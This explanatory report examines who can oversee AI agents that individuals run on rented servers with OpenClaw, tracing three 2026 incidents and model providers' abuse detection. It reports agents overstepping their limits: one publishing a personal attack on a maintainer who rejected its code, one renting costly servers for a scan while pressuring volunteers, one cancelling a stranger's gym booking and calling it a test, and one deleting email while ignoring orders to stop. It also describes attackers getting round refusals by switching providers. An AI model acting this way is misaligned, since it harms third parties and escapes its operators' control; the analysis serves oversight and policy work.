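# Who oversees autonomous AI agents that private individuals run on rented servers

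## How a privately run agent is built and which companies it depends on

An AI agent is software in which an AI model repeatedly chooses and takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, to reach a goal. The large AI laboratories sell their own agents and can monitor them as they would any other product. But anyone can also build an agent from a rented server, a free program and paid access to a commercial model. The person who does this, called the operator, pays for the agent and holds its accounts. The agent can then stay online for months, answering email, posting on websites and buying things, with no laboratory supervising it.

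A privately run agent depends on several kinds of company. A host rents out the server. A model provider runs the AI model that answers the agent's requests and sells access to it over the internet, whether or not it built the model. Payment firms handle the payments to both, and for whatever the agent buys. Any of these companies might notice that an agent is doing harm, identify its operator or cut the agent off. How well each could do so depends a good deal on how the agent is built, because the design determines which records each company holds.

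### OpenClaw

The best-known program for building such agents is OpenClaw. Peter Steinberger, a software developer, began it as a weekend project in November 2025, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. He first published it as Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot under trademark pressure and soon settled on the present name, according to the United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*. By mid-February 2026 Willison (2026) counted 196,000 stars, the bookmarks that users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like. By 26 August the project had about 388,000 stars, and users had made some 81,000 copies of the code to modify for themselves. Stars and copies don't measure how many agents are running. DeepLearning.AI's *Agents Unleashed* put installations in the millions within days of the project's breakthrough in January,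 but gave no source for the number. Version 2.0 came out at the end of August, according to Dotson's (2026) *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates*.

OpenAI has since recruited Steinberger, and the code is moving to an independent foundation, according to All Things Open's *OpenClaw*. The foundation has little means of overseeing operators, because the code is public and runs on the operator's machine, and no step in the official set-up guide involves registering with the project. An operator could also switch to other software, such as Nous Research's rival program Hermes, which can wake itself at intervals in much the same way, according to the company's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*.

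### From rented server to running agent

The operator starts by renting a virtual private server (VPS), a share of a physical server that the customer controls and pays for by the hour or month. OpenClaw's *Hetzner*, the official guide for customers of the German host Hetzner, lists as requirements a VPS with root access (full administrative control), a way to log in remotely, a firewall, credentials for a model, and about 20 minutes. An earlier edition of the guide was aimed at anyone who wanted "OpenClaw 24/7 for ~$5", which is roughly the monthly rent of a small server and does not include the model's charges.

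Operators can choose from many hosts. OpenClaw's list includes Microsoft's and Google's clouds, a free tier at Oracle, and Hostinger, which installs the program with one click. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by Bau Lab, a research group that runs several such agents, describes a tool that starts an agent on a machine from the host Fly.io with a single command. OpenClaw's list also includes the Raspberry Pi, a small computer that an operator can keep at home instead of using a host.

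OpenClaw keeps the agent's instructions in plain text files that the operator writes and the agent can edit. SOUL.md covers persona, boundaries and tone, AGENTS.md holds operating instructions and memory, and USER.md describes the person the agent works for. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the program copies these files, trimmed if they are long, into the system prompt at the start of each new session. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before any message. This matters for oversight because an operator who writes "harass this person" into SOUL.md repeatedly sends that sentence to the model provider.

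The agent needs an API key to use a model. The key is a secret code that links each request to a paying account with the model provider. OpenClaw stores it in a database file on the server, next to the transcripts of the agent's sessions. The operator chooses the provider and can switch by editing a line of configuration. Providers typically charge by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word.

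The agent also needs accounts to act in the world. The Hetzner guide mentions WhatsApp, Telegram and Gmail, and operators can also connect calendars, social networks and payment methods. An agent may also open accounts itself. *Agents Unleashed* reports one user's claim that their agent registered a phone number unprompted and called in the morning to ask what was up. The project's maintainers advise giving an agent its own server and accounts, and keeping the operator's personal Apple and Google profiles off the machine. This is sound security advice, but it also means that a carefully set up agent carries fewer traces of its operator.

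The last step makes the agent autonomous. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes always-on agents as running indefinitely and "deciding how and when to act across many sessions". OpenClaw does this with a timer. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the program by default prompts the model every 30 minutes (every hour with some Anthropic log-ins) to read a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, and follow it strictly. If nothing needs attention, the model answers with a fixed code word, which the program discards. The operator can also have the agent rewrite the checklist when it becomes outdated.

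The default setting allows up to 48 wake-ups a day, and the program sends the operator no report of them unless the operator chooses a destination for messages. The provider, however, can receive the agent's whole conversation history with each run, which the documentation estimates at about 100,000 tokens. Operators can save money by turning on a setting that starts every run afresh, which cuts what the provider receives to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens per run.

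### One action, traced

Suppose someone sends an agent a Telegram message asking it to post a comment under a news article. Telegram has a record of the message and of the agent's account. On the rented server, OpenClaw combines the message with the instruction files, earlier conversation and a description of the available tools. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that OpenClaw then sends all of this to the model provider as a standard API call, the same kind any other program would make.

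The model returns either a text reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular tool with particular settings. Here it might be a request to open the article in a browser. OpenClaw carries out the request on the rented server, not on the provider's computers, and sends the result back to the model. The model then produces the next tool call, and the cycle repeats until the comment is posted. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* gives the official sequence as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence. In the persistence step, the program writes a record of what happened to a file on the server's disk.

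The newspaper's website logs the user account that posted the comment and an IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet) belonging to the host, but not the API key. The provider's logs contain the key and very probably the text of the comment, but may not include the name under which the agent posted. The host can match the IP address to a customer, but normally can't read the traffic because it is encrypted. Only the operator's server has a record of every step, and the operator can erase it. Attribution, which means linking an agent's observed behaviour to the account or person responsible, therefore usually requires two or more companies to compare records.

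| Company | What it sees | What it cannot see | Whom it can identify | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Customer's account and payments; the server's IP address; amount and destination of traffic | Content of encrypted traffic; in ordinary operation, the agent's instructions and transcripts | The customer renting the server, if the sign-up details are true | The server, and with it the agent, until the operator restores a copy elsewhere |
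| Model provider | Instructions, messages, tool calls and tool results that the agent sends to its model | Activity on the server that never enters a request; requests to other providers | The holder of the account behind the API key | The key or account; the agent loses this model until the operator connects another |
| Payment firm | Payer, payee, amount and time | What the server, the model or the agent does | The holder of the card or bank account | Payments; server and model keep working until a bill falls due or credit runs out |
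| Affected website | The agent's posts, messages or purchases on the site; its user account and IP address | The instructions; the operator; often, whether a person or a program is at work | Its own registered user and, through public registers of IP addresses, the host | The agent's account and access on that site only |

In practice, one company may fill two of the table's four rows. DigitalOcean's documentation shows that it offers OpenClaw to customers of its servers and also sells them access to models. More often, the record is spread across more companies. OpenClaw lets an operator use one model for ordinary work and a cheaper one for the half-hourly wake-ups. It also works with OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests on to many companies' models. The company running the model may then know only the intermediary as its customer.

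Attackers already spread their work in this way. Krebs on Security (2026) relays an account by Amazon's cloud division of a Russian-speaking hacker who broke into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries over five weeks. By Amazon's account, the hacker used one commercial AI service as the main planner and another for help inside particular networks. Neither AI provider would have been able to see the whole operation from its own logs. An operator can also avoid some of the companies that agents usually depend on. With suitable hardware, an operator can run an open-weight model, whose files are public, without any provider, and some hosts and sellers may accept cryptocurrency from a wallet that no company controls.

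### What a laboratory's own safeguards cover

An agent running on Anthropic's model, for example, comes with only some of Anthropic's safeguards. The model is still trained to refuse certain requests, and a provider can scan whatever passes through its API and close accounts that break its terms. But many of the protections in a laboratory's own product are in the software around the model, and in a private agent that software belongs to the operator.

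In June 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta in which it hosts customers' agents, runs them on a schedule, and keeps their API keys in a vault so that the agents never have access to the keys in plain text, according to Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026). Because Anthropic runs the schedule and holds the credentials as well as supplying the model, it could stop one of these agents directly. With OpenClaw, the schedule and credentials are on a server that Anthropic has no access to, so Anthropic can only stop answering the agent's requests to the model.

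OpenClaw's developers treat these controls as part of the software around the model. They write on the project's blog that users who run OpenAI's models through Codex, OpenAI's agent software, get Codex's controls, including a component called Guardian that checks actions one by one. An operator who calls the same models directly does not get Guardian, so the person it might need to restrain decides whether it applies.

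OpenClaw can confine the agent's tools to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the machine, but the operator has to enable this. Otherwise, OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* warns, tools can reach files elsewhere on the server. The maintainers told GitHub that tighter restrictions had drawn complaints from users. DigitalOcean's version adds sandboxing and access tokens by default. The law firm Baker Botts therefore overstated the case in early 2026 when it described OpenClaw as deployment without scope limits, monitoring or any means of override.

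For people outside the set-up, though, the firm's description is mostly accurate. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction between threats to an agent and threats through it. Sandboxes and access tokens mostly address threats to the agent and accidents that hurt its owner. They do much less to protect a stranger whom the agent defrauds or defames, and an operator with root access can remove these protections.

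### Noticing, identifying, stopping

Overseeing an agent involves noticing harm, identifying the operator and stopping the agent. These three tasks require different information, and different companies often handle them.

The person an agent harms is often the first to notice, as the programmer Scott Shambaugh was when the agent MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). The host sees a server making ordinary web connections. The model provider may see the offending text, but among many other requests, and often without knowing whether the situation described in the request is real. The companies therefore often learn of the problem through an abuse report, a complaint to a host or other service that one of its customers is causing harm. The victim can find the host by looking up the IP address in a public register, and then write to it.

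Identifying the operator depends on what the companies know about their customers. Banks must verify a customer's identity before or during service, which is called a know-your-customer (KYC) check. Without one, a host or provider may have little more than an email address and a payment record. Even when the name is verified, the account holder or the machine's owner may be a victim while someone else controls the agent. Krebs on Security cites Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester who found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. A misconfigured panel can give a visitor every credential the agent uses, including API keys. Krebs also describes an attacker who secretly installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers through a tampered update to a coding tool.

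Stopping an agent can be hard even when it is obvious what is going wrong and whose agent it is. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, watched her OpenClaw agent delete the messages in her inbox and ignore her orders to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the computer it was on. If the agent had been on a rented server, the host could have shut it down remotely without knowing anything about her. Cutting off the agent's Telegram account would not have been enough, because OpenClaw carries out its scheduled runs even when it has nowhere to send a message.

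A host or provider can stop an agent without knowing who runs it, but keeping it stopped is harder because the agent's instructions, memory and credentials are files. An operator with a backup can load them onto another company's server and continue under a new account, unless that company can recognise the customer.

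## Cases of harm by privately run agents, and who stopped them

Few incidents involving privately run agents are publicly documented well enough to show who noticed the harm, who could have identified the operator and who ended it. The three best documented all date from 2026. In February an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. In May an agent ran up a large cloud bill while trying to scan a hobbyists' network. In August the Australian press reported that an agent had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. Nobody has proved that any of the three operators meant to hurt anyone, which separates these cases from deliberate criminal use of agents. The people involved have not reported any host, model provider or payment firm stepping in before the operator did.

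### MJ Rathbun

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun, which presented itself as an OpenClaw agent, submitted a change that would have made part of the library faster. Shambaugh rejected it. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new code contributions, and he had written up this task as an exercise for newcomers. The agent then researched him and attacked him by name in a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog.

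The post won the agent some support. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story in an article that attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It later withdrew the article.

Shambaugh was the first to notice the attack, and he already knew that an AI agent had written it, but not whose agent it was. He asked the public for help in analysing its behaviour, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. In the instalment subtitled *Forensics and More Fallout*, Shambaugh reports that the account was active for 59 hours straight, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, with actions at regular intervals day and night. The attack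 appeared eight hours into this period, and an apology followed before it ended. The pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, but weaker evidence on whether a person had ordered the attack, because the operator could have messaged the agent at any point.

Shambaugh also asked anyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. He asked the owner to prove it by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would have shown that the person controlled the agent without revealing their name.

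The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack, and Shambaugh published the statement in *The Operator Came Forward*. The agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from it. The operator did not name a host, so the virtual machine may have been on a rented server or a home computer. The operator also switched among several models from several providers, so that no single company saw all of the agent's work.

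By the operator's account, the agent ran with minimal supervision. Its job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. It scheduled its own reminders to look for comments and new projects, and it kept a blog so the operator could read about its work there and receive fewer messages. When it reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After it reported the angry reaction to its post, the operator wrote "you should act more professional" and left it running.

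The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One clause of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but judging by the rest of the passage, a "not" seems to be missing.

Shambaugh weighed three explanations and gave odds for each:

- **The agent acted without instruction or approval: 75%.** It researched and wrote faster than a person could, and its style differed from the operator's misspelt, wandering prose. Even the apostrophes were of a different kind. It later apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a person trying to provoke people.
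- **The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it: 20%.** The operator is anonymous, waited six days and may have invented the published instructions. No activity logs are public beyond those from GitHub.
- **A human wrote the post, or had a chatbot write it, and pretended to be an agent: 5%.** Nothing like this attack had happened before, and people do pose as agents. Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

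The 75% covers two possibilities. The operator may have written a combative SOUL.md, the agent's persona file, or the agent may have made the file more combative by editing it. Shambaugh thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the two. The file contains "Your a scientific programming God!", with a spelling mistake that looks human, but other lines resemble AI writing. The operator claimed not to know when the line "Don't stand down" was added.

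The model providers may be able to settle this. Because SOUL.md goes to the model with each new session, the providers' logs, if they kept them, would contain successive versions of the file, along with the operator's short replies. The rotation among providers scattered those versions over several companies, but the company whose model wrote the attack post must have processed its text.

That company may not have had any reason to stop it. Shambaugh found no sign of jailbreaking, the use of contrived prompts to get around a model's safety training. The published SOUL.md contains instructions to have strong opinions, swear when it suits, support free speech, not be an asshole and not leak private information. A filter for orders to harass someone would have found none in this file. If the operator ordered the attack, the order would be in the logs, but if the agent acted alone, a provider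 would have had to recognise the harm from the post itself.

GitHub was better placed to act than any model provider. The agent published its code, comments and blog posts through GitHub's command-line tool, so GitHub had all of its public output, as well as the account's sign-up details and the IP addresses it connected from. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record, and asked the operator to shut the agent down. The account became inactive at about the time the operator's statement appeared, roughly a week after the attack. One of the agent's last posts was titled *My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out*.

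Bystanders may also have tried to stop the agent. Two commenters on Shambaugh's blog reported that people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a string of text that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. The agent was still submitting code at the time. An operator who can switch to another company's model can easily get around such a block.

### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a private network on which volunteers practise using the routing technology that connects the internet's networks. Newcomers register by submitting a pull request, a proposed change to a shared file, which a maintainer must accept. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a participant's account of an agent's attempt to join.

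On 9 May 2026 an account named JertLinc3522 asked the administrators to do its registration for it. It said it was a friendly AI agent whose user wanted an index of the network, and that it had a deadline because its key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, would expire the following week. The maintainers told it to read the guide and to ask its owner for permission to write code. Less than two hours after the request first came up in the group's chat channel, a participant called burble worried that the word "index" implied scanning everyone's machines.

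Scans are fairly common on DN42, and Lan Tian writes that many participants don't object to them. But this agent planned a much larger operation. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), it chose five AWS machines, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit connection, plus supporting services. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have handled the job.

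*An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI assistance from Lan Tian's write-up, reports that the agent proposed hourly scans at a combined 100 gigabits per second, while many participants had connections of between 0.1 and 1 gigabit per second. The target address block contains about 2^120 addresses. By burble's rough estimate, scanning even one standard subnet, which holds 2^64 addresses, would take on the order of a thousand years at that speed. The scan would therefore have flooded the volunteers' servers without producing the index.

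The operator shut the agent down while the pull request was still waiting for approval. The only clear loss was the operator's own, because the agent had already rented the servers. It had pressed the maintainers by telling them that the servers were "standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour".

Once the participants understood the plan, they tacitly agreed to waste the agent's money, and they enjoyed doing it. They gave it pointless calculations, had it design an opt-out procedure, and sent it to a web page of machine-generated nonsense, which it correctly reported as random words. Neither InfoQ's account nor the blog post mentions anyone complaining to AWS, although the participants had spotted the problem and could have sent an abuse report.

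The operator stopped the agent after about 24 hours, explaining on the pull request that there were "much charges on card". About an hour later, someone claiming to be the same user emailed the DN42 mailing list, saying the bill was $6,531.30 and asking for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The five machines were only part of the cost. The operator later explained that the agent had repeatedly deployed the same template, duplicating everything in it.

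AWS had useful information well before the operator did, including the customer's account and card details from the start. InfoQ notes that AWS's activity log records the launch of a machine within minutes, while the cost can take up to 24 hours to appear in the billing data. But there is no report of AWS questioning the launches or contacting the operator about them. The operator noticed when several charges reached the card, according to Kelly, who analysed Lan Tian's account for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents. The first known warning from AWS was its bill, about a day in. The card company passed on the charges, and there is no report of it doing anything else. AWS later cut the bill to $1,894, by the operator's account.

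Kelly notes that nobody outside knows whether the operator had set up any of AWS's spending alerts, so the case can't show that an alert failed. It does fit a known weakness in them. According to AWS documentation that Kelly quotes, budget information updates up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, so an agent that deploys servers in a loop can spend a great deal between updates. Customers can also set limits that block requests for expensive machines, but they have to do so in advance.

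AWS would have learned about the spending from a faster alert, but very little about the harm, because five large machines are an ordinary order for a big cloud company. The plan was harmful because of what the agent meant to do with the machines, and the evidence of that was in DN42's public pages and in the requests to the agent's model. InfoQ, Kelly and the blog post do not name the model or its provider. They also do not establish where the agent ran, since it could have rented the AWS machines from anywhere.

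Some participants suspected a scam from the beginning, and the request for Ethereum added to their suspicion. Kelly found that the original request is behind a log-in and that the email is missing from the public archive, so the only evidence is Lan Tian's write-up and the operator's own statements. The operator's later behaviour counts somewhat against a scam. The operator dropped the request after the participants refused to pay. Someone trying to raise more money would also have had little reason to report that AWS had forgiven most of the bill. Only AWS could confirm the figures.

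The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". The DN42 participants banned the agent and, according to InfoQ, adopted a rule that only real people may take part.

### The gym booking agent

ABC News in Australia first reported the third case on 10 August 2026, and Information Age, published by the Australian Computer Society, retells it with added interviews. A man called Andrew in the reports was using OpenClaw as a personal assistant and asked it to book his morning gym classes. The agent found that it could reserve places months ahead. The it-daily article *Autonomous Hack Targets Gym Booking* explains that the gym's website limited how early customers could book, but the software interface behind it apparently did not.

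Andrew, who was fourth on a waiting list, then asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent found that the interface let one customer cancel another's reservation. It tried this on the person in first place, and it worked. The agent described the cancellation as a test and reported that Andrew was now third. When he asked it to put the other customer back, it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back".

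Going by these reports, nobody outside discovered the intrusion on their own. Andrew learned of it when the agent described its actions to him, and the booking software company learned of it from an email about the flaw that he had the agent write and send. Information Age does not mention the removed customer noticing anything. That person would have seen a missing booking and had little reason to suspect an AI agent.

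Information Age does not report where the agent ran. If it ran on a computer in Andrew's home, no hosting company could have switched it off. The booking company was best placed to identify him, because he was presumably logged in as a customer of the gym. Willison (2026) identifies the model as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was already in use in February, but Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Information Age that the exact model had not been specified. Steinberger added that the newest models from the leading laboratories usually refuse to do such things. Their refusals protect other people only if the operator has chosen one of those models.

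If the model was Anthropic's, Anthropic's computers generated the agent's statement that the interface had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations". Anthropic would then have had a plainer description of the harm in its own records than any other company in the three cases. But security testers write similar sentences every day with their clients' permission, and the provider could not have told from the wording whether Andrew had the gym's permission. Information Age does not report any action by Anthropic.

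The evidence is weaker than Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) implies by calling the episode Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, and the most popular comment in a Reddit discussion of the case gave this as a reason to distrust him. ABC published parts of his conversation with the agent, but Information Age quotes no confirmation from the gym or the software company. Australia's cyber security agency says the user had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it (ASD, 2026), but it attributes the facts to ABC and does not claim to have checked them.

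### Comparing the cases

| | MJ Rathbun | DN42 scan | Gym booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent ran | Virtual machine, host unknown | Unknown; it rented machines from AWS | Unknown |
| Model | Several, from several providers | Unknown | Claude, reportedly Opus 4.6 |
| Harm | Published attack on a named person | Bill of $6,531, later $1,894; planned scan never began | Stranger lost a place on a waiting list |
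| Who noticed | The target | DN42 participants, then the operator from card charges | The operator, from the agent's report |
| Who could probably identify the operator | GitHub, the model providers, any host | AWS, the card company | The booking company, the model provider |
| Who stopped it | The operator | The operator | Nobody shut it down; the operator reported the flaw |
| How long it took | About a week after the post | About 24 hours | Unreported |

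The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email fits the same pattern: she noticed the harm, she was the operator and she stopped it.

The cases in the table show hosts and model providers failing to step in unprompted, but they do not show what a company would do with a good complaint. None of the reports mentions a victim or bystander asking a host or model provider to act. Shambaugh had no host to write to, because the agent's public activity pointed only to GitHub. The DN42 participants knew that the machines were at AWS but preferred to play with the agent. The removed gym customer probably never knew there was anything to report.

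To step in unprompted, the companies would also have needed different kinds of information. AWS would have had to recognise that an ordinary order served a damaging plan. A model provider would have had to judge that a blog post was defamatory, or that a cancelled booking belonged to a stranger. Even if a victim had complained, the companies would have been slowed because nothing linked an agent's public name to an account with a provider.

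The rules of the places the agents tried to enter did more good. Matplotlib's maintainers kept the agent's code out, and DN42's approval step kept the scan from starting. The gym's booking system had no such check. Niusha Shafiabady, who heads the IT discipline at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the AI had not created that flaw but had found it faster than a human would. Websites can fix weaknesses like this one without knowing who runs an agent. Shambaugh had no such defence, because the attack on him appeared on a blog the agent controlled.

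### How the cases became public

All of these incidents became known because someone chose to publicise them, usually someone with uncommon advantages. Shambaugh knew how OpenClaw worked, had already removed his personal details from data brokers' files, and had hours free on the day of the attack to write a reply. He expects that the next thousand targets won't be so well prepared. Lan Tian filed the DN42 story under "Fun", and it reached a large audience a month later through the discussion site Hacker News, while Andrew went to a journalist. Incidents in which an agent quietly cheats a stranger who has no blog are much less likely to appear in any collection of cases.

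Harmless agents are also underreported. Lan Tian briefly mentions another agent that had asked to join DN42 about two months earlier, submitted a correct registration and then never connected. Other participants complained of a recent surge in registrations by language models, but nobody appears to have counted them. Without a count of the agents in operation, it is impossible to calculate a rate of harm from the four known incidents.

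Official collections don't solve this, because they draw on the same publicity. *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies an episode of uncontrolled email deletion based on a news article.

The operators' statements need particular care because each operator had a reason to slant them. MJ Rathbun's operator would look less responsible if the agent had acted alone. The DN42 operator was asking for money, and Andrew's employer sells AI. Their accounts may still be accurate, and Shambaugh's activity data supports part of one. But the details that matter most for oversight, such as which models ran, what the operator typed and when the operator found out, come almost entirely from the operators.

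Cases are also more likely to become public when the operator was the one who stopped the agent. If a host had suspended MJ Rathbun's server in the first hour, Shambaugh would have had nothing to report beyond a rejected pull request. When companies stop agents early, the evidence is mainly in their own records, which outsiders see only if the companies publish them.

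## What model providers have detected and stopped

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on customers they caught misusing their models, and Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it bans. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), up from the 690,000 that Anthropic (2025) reported for the same months a year earlier.

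The bans cover chatbot users as well as people running agents, and the offences range from fraud to using the service from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic gives no breakdown, so the total doesn't measure how often it stops a harmful agent. Nor does the total measure how often Anthropic bans the wrong people. Customers filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and won 42,000, or about 11%. In the previous half-year they won about 3%, based on figures in the blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*. But a false-positive rate, the share of innocent customers whom Anthropic wrongly flags, would also have to count the innocent people who never appealed.

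### How providers find abuse

Providers check requests automatically with classifiers, programs trained to recognise particular kinds of content, such as malware or plans for fraud. A classifier that checks requests one at a time will miss a lot of misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be detectable only when software compares many requests.

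Providers can use links between accounts to identify an operator before the model receives any request. On 22 October 2024, a North Korean group opened four accounts with Anthropic, using internet addresses that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already linked to the group. Anthropic's systems banned two of the accounts before they sent any prompts, and the group abandoned the other two, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025).

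Providers find some abuse only when a person looks for it. Through what it calls ad hoc threat hunting, Anthropic found a Chinese group that had used Claude against Vietnamese telecoms companies and government databases over nine months. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking malware developer with Clio, a tool that analyses usage automatically while protecting customers' privacy. Samples of that developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site, within two hours of Claude writing the code, so even a provider that detects abuse quickly may be too late.

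Model providers also get leads from outside. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools. For example, an independent researcher alerted Anthropic to a Telegram bot for romance scammers that had more than 10,000 monthly users and advertised Claude as its "high EQ model".

Once investigators know what a customer was doing, Anthropic can warn the customer, suspend the account or close it. It also tries to identify who is behind the activity when the evidence allows, and uses the case to train new detectors.

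### What providers keep, and the argument over privacy

Detecting and stopping misuse depends on the records that providers keep. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets out the rules for customers who use an API key. Anthropic deletes their prompts and the model's answers within 30 days, unless a classifier has flagged them as breaking Anthropic's usage rules. It can keep flagged text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. OpenAI similarly keeps prompts, responses and classifier results in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or it is needed to prevent harm. It treats account details, usage statistics and billing information as a separate category.

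If a provider deletes requests after 30 days, someone harmed by an agent has about a month to seek those records. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward six days after the attack on Scott Shambaugh, when such a provider would still have had the requests behind the post. It would have deleted them by the end of March 2026 unless a classifier had flagged them. There is a fair chance that no classifier did, because the published instructions contained no order to harass anyone.

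Some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps none of their text. They may handle medical records or unpublished research, and confidentiality rules may bar them from leaving copies with an AI company. In June 2026 Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It now keeps these models' prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers the models, including other companies' clouds.

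Anthropic responds to the privacy objection by saying that, by default, no employee can read the text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in controlled circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a different approach from OpenAI, a system called Private Safety Processing that looks for patterns across a customer's requests. The text stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys only the customer holds. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), staff learn the category and severity of a problem but can't see the text, even after the system flags it. Customers who want to contest a decision can choose to share more.

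OpenAI's design protects customers better, but it makes ambiguous cases harder to judge. An attack and an authorised security test can produce the same alert, and somebody usually has to read the exchange to tell them apart. An honest tester has a reason to share the exchange, so a customer's refusal would be some evidence of an attack, but not enough to identify or warn a victim.

The dispute matters less for privately run agents than for hospitals and banks. OpenAI exempts only approved customers from its ordinary logging, and a person with a $5 server and a new API key is unlikely to be one of them, so OpenAI probably logs their requests.

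### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group's own software held the overall plan and passed Claude one technical job at a time, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password. Private agents divide the work in the same way. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

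Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking into it. Claude's output sometimes included made-up results or passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check it.

The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic detected the campaign on its own and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. It has not said how many of the break-ins happened before it detected the campaign.

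Anthropic detected the group by its sustained activity. At its peak the software sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. An OpenClaw agent that wakes every half-hour and publishes one nasty blog post produces far less traffic, so this detection is little evidence that Anthropic would catch such an agent.

### The Mexican government breaches

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* attributes the campaign to a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* mentions a small group. At the federal tax authority alone, the attacker accessed about 195 million taxpayer records and built a tool to look people up in real time.

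An outside security company, Gambit Security, discovered the campaign. The attacker had left logs of conversations with Claude open to the internet, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government*. The attacker already had the data by the time Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. An Anthropic spokesperson told the news site Engadget about the investigation and bans in a statement relayed by Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*.

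When Claude refused some requests, the attacker asked another company's model, ChatGPT, how to move deeper into the network and organise the stolen passwords, according to Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*. Claude's refusals slowed one part of the attack at most.

Of the published cases, this one is the most useful for judging the providers, because the evidence did not come from them. A long and very damaging operation ran through two leading providers and came to light because the attacker left a server without a password. Otherwise, the public record might contain no trace of the AI's role.

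### The reports of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several ran for long periods with little human attention. One group, apparently based in the Chinese city of Changsha and including two undergraduates, ran thirteen agents on a schedule to collect documents from public websites, including those of the US military. The group also targeted about 50 organisations and stole student data from an education company.

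These scheduled agents resemble a privately run OpenClaw agent more closely than most published cases do. Their detection shows that a provider can spot unattended software among its customers. It is less clear whether Anthropic would have noticed the thirteen agents if the same people hadn't been developing attacks on security products with Claude.

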